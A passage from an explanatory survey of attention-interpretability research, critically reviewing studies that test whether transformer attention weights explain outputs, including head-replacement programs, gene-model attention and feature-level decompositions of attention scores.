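Before interpreting an unchanged output, a researcher also has to check that the intervention changed the attention. Duggal, Ramanna and Vassiliades (2026), in *Concept-Grounded Attention*, added a learned bias based on a graph of related concepts. With the bias on, the model gave 2.76 times as much attention to the concepts it needed for an answer as to distractors, but the ratio was the same with the bias off. The bias was about 10,000 times smaller than the attention scores, and it changed no answers. Without this control, a researcher could have wrongly concluded that the graph had redirected attention and that redirecting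 attention made no difference.

### Replacing heads with short programs

Another way to test an explanation of an attention head is to write it as a program and run the program in place of the head's attention. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, did this for GPT-2, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3.2-3B. They gave a language model examples of each head's attention on simple children's stories and had it write a Python function that predicts the attention map from the text alone. The programs follow rules such as attending to the first token, the previous token or a grammatically related word. Writing them for four models, including BERT, cost about $150.

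Hayes and colleagues scored each program by intersection over union (IoU), the sum of the smaller of each pair of weights divided by the sum of the larger. Because every row of both maps sums to one, this is a version of total variation distance:

IoU = (1 − T) / (1 + T),

where T is the mean TVD over the rows. For each head, they chose the best program from the whole collection, which was usually one written for a different head. The mean IoU was 69% in GPT-2 and 79% in Llama-3.2-3B, equivalent to a TVD of about 0.18 and 0.12.

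They then ran the models with the programs' attention weights in place of the heads' own, but kept the heads' value vectors. They started with the heads that the programs matched best. When they replaced a quarter of the heads (168 of the 672 in Llama-3.2-3B), perplexity rose by as little as 16% on average. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so the loss rose by 0.15. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, they could replace 30% to 40% of heads without a significant drop in accuracy.

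These figures are less impressive when compared with deletion, which sets the same heads' outputs to zero. Deletion raised perplexity more than the programs did in GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B, but in TinyLlama the two were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads were altered. Hayes and colleagues infer that many of the easiest heads to describe are attention sinks that contribute almost nothing. On the benchmarks, the programs did no better than deletion until about a third of TinyLlama's heads and half of GPT-2's were altered. Each benchmark had only 200 questions, so a drop of a few points would be hard to detect.

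A second control gives the clearest evidence that attention patterns matter. When Hayes and colleagues gave heads a program of the wrong type, perplexity rose by more than 1,000% once 5% to 10% of heads had been changed, which is far worse than deleting them. This is likely because a head that normally attends to a sink adds almost nothing to the model's computation, but adds a large, irrelevant vector when the program makes it attend to ordinary words. A model may therefore depend on a head's attention staying on the sink even if removing the head would do little harm.

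The study doesn't compare the programs with each head's average attention map, which Hassid and colleagues found to be a surprisingly good substitute in other transformers. That comparison would show how much of the programs' success comes from responding to the particular text. Even a program that reproduced a head's attention perfectly would not explain the head's value vectors.

### More attention without more influence

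In the experiments so far, researchers changed the attention and left the text alone. Santana and Vico (2026), in *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models*, changed the text instead. They gave Qwen3.5-4B 50 tasks with a command-line tool that always failed. After repeated failures, they inserted a message and recorded whether the model gave up on the task. Some messages offered technical advice, while others were supportive, acknowledging that the failure wasn't the model's fault and that it could stop. They also tried the supportive first-person message with its words shuffled.

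| Message | Words | Attention to the message | Tasks abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 8% |
| Technical, impersonal | 24 | 0.250 | 8% |
| Technical, first person | 30 | 0.295 | 12% |
| Supportive, first person | 36 | 0.427 | 36% |
| Supportive, impersonal | 42 | 0.466 | 14% |
| Supportive, first person, scrambled | 36 | 0.548 | 8% |

The amount of attention a message receives is a poor predictor of its effect. The scrambled message received the most attention but left behaviour at the baseline, while the coherent version more than quadrupled the rate of giving up despite receiving less attention.

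Santana and Vico attribute the order of the attention values to how surprising the words were. For the four coherent messages, length is a simpler explanation. The values must be totals over each message, because 36 words with a weight of 0.4 each would add up to far more than one. They also rise in the same order as the word counts. The coherent messages received between 0.010 and 0.012 per word, and the scrambled one received 0.015. Comparing the scrambled and coherent versions avoids this problem because both versions contain the same words.

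The attention figures come from 36 of the tasks and a single layer, the last of the eight that use ordinary attention, averaged over its heads. This average could miss a few heads elsewhere that responded to the coherent message. The experiment also can't show that attention to the message was unimportant, because the researchers changed the message itself. To test that, they could keep the supportive message and block attention to it. If the model then gave up in 8% of tasks, attention to the message would be necessary for its effect, even though the total amount of attention doesn't predict the size of the effect.

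Experiments that alter individual positions also show a mismatch between attention and influence. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) describes a model that reads a sequence of numbers from number theory, one per position. The researchers replaced the model's internal values at each position in turn and measured the effect on its output. Position 31 had the largest effect, although it received less than 0.01 of the attention in the head they report. Position 11 was one of the two most attended positions but was not among the ten most influential. The attention maps were useful for finding the general pattern that prime-numbered positions matter, but not for ranking positions by influence.

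Attention weights can also be a poor guide to how much an input affects the output when a network attends to its own earlier layers instead of to tokens. In *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026), the feedforward parts of a network gave 60% of their weight to the current block of layers and less than half as much to the original token vectors. Yet cutting off the token vectors lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 6.38, about five times as much as cutting off the current block.

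### Attention between genes

Geneformer and scGPT are transformers that take the activity of genes in a single cell as input. Researchers have used strong attention between two genes in these models as a sign that one regulates the other, which is a causal claim. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, tested this inference against laboratory experiments that suppressed one gene at a time and recorded which others responded.

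Geneformer's attention can be used to predict which genes respond when another gene is suppressed. The score is the probability that a gene that responded ranks above one that didn't, so 0.5 is chance. Attention scored 0.704, and the correlation between each gene's activity and the suppressed gene's scored 0.703. Ranking genes by how much their activity varies, without considering the suppressed gene, scored 0.881. Adding attention to a predictor based on such simple properties lowered its score by 0.0004. In a second type of cell, attention did better than correlation (0.748 against 0.658) but still added only 0.0001 to the predictor's score. This is strong evidence that, for predicting these responses, attention contains nothing useful beyond basic statistics about each gene.

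Kendiukhov ranked Geneformer's 324 attention heads by how well their attention matched a database of known regulatory pairs, then altered heads and measured how well the model predicted the experiments. Removing the top 50 heads lowered the score from 0.704 to 0.701, which was not statistically significant, whereas removing 20 random heads caused a significant drop to 0.697. Making attention uniform in the top 10 heads gave 0.703. Kendiukhov concludes that the "regulatory" heads make no causal contribution to these predictions.

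But the score appears to come from the attention weights in layer 13, which also give 0.704 when nothing is altered. If so, changes in later layers can't affect it. This would explain why removing every head in layer 14, or the feedforward part of layer 15, left the score at exactly 0.704. It could also explain why random heads seemed to matter more. The database matches were best in late layers, while a random selection includes earlier heads that feed into layer 13.

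Kendiukhov also found that removing the top-ranked heads changed the model's output 23 times as much as removing random ones. So Geneformer's predictions do depend on these heads, even though removing them has little effect on one score computed from attention.

### Why a head attends where it does

A heat map also leaves open why a head chose one token over another. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, address this at Anthropic by breaking attention scores into interpretable parts. They use sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden vector as a sum of a few features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Because a score is a dot product between a transformed query vector and a transformed key vector, it splits into a sum over pairs of features:

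score = (1/√dₖ) Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (W_Q fᵢ) · (W_K fⱼ) + other terms

Here aᵢ is the strength of feature fᵢ at the query token, and bⱼ is the strength of fⱼ at the key token. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) derives the same sum and shows that the other terms include biases. In practice they also include whatever the features do not capture.

Kamath and colleagues altered attention in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The heads responsible attend to "Sally" partly because of a feature for names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers suppressed this feature in the keys of 3% to 10% of the model's heads, the model predicted generic aunt names instead. They needed fewer than half as many heads if they froze the attention of the others. They suspect that when one head stops attending to a token,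 later heads start attending to it and compensate. This possible compensation is another reason not to conclude that a head is unimportant just because altering it has no effect.

In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the relevant heads attended to the option with a "correct answer" feature. Moving this feature to another option changed the model's answer. These edits affect only what determines the attention weights in the chosen heads and leave their value vectors unchanged, so they are much better evidence that attention caused an output than removing a head would be.

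Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, find such features without training an autoencoder. The researcher picks a property, such as belonging to the category the prompt asks about, and compares queries q with keys k that do and don't match it:

ΔC = E[qkᵀ | match] − E[qkᵀ | no match]

E is an average over many examples. The head matches that property using the directions in which ΔC is large. In Llama 3.1 8B, five directions were enough to represent five categories, such as fruits and animals. Swapping two tokens' keys along these directions moved much, but not all, of the attention from one token to the other. For prompts that list which object is in which box, Lee and colleagues found separate directions for an object's identity and its place in the list. Swapping both moved most of the attention, while swapping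 random directions had almost no effect.

These experiments measured where attention moved but not whether the model's answer changed, so they explain only the attention. The method also finds only properties the researcher thought to look for. Kamath and colleagues' method doesn't have this limitation, but it explains scores one token at a time and has no automatic way to find the features that made a head attend less to the alternatives.

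Another approach is to train a model further so that its attention is sparse, which leaves less to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) does this, then traces a remaining link between two tokens to features on each side. The explanation applies to the retrained model, which may not work the same way as the original.

### From where a head reads to why the model answered

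These experiments don't undermine the claim that a head reads from a certain position, because that follows from the weights and value vectors. The claim that this reading explains the output needs much more evidence, as another of Kamath and colleagues' examples shows. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, heads at the colour word attend to "banana". One group does this when the colour fits and another when it doesn't, and the two groups send different information to later layers.

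A heat map averaged over heads could therefore look nearly the same for both prompts, even though the answers are opposite. It would correctly show that the model read from "banana" but would not explain either answer. The researchers could explain the answers only after separating the heads and identifying the features that activated each group. They then tested this explanation by replacing "yellow" with "red" in only those heads' queries. Attention moved from the first group to the second, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".
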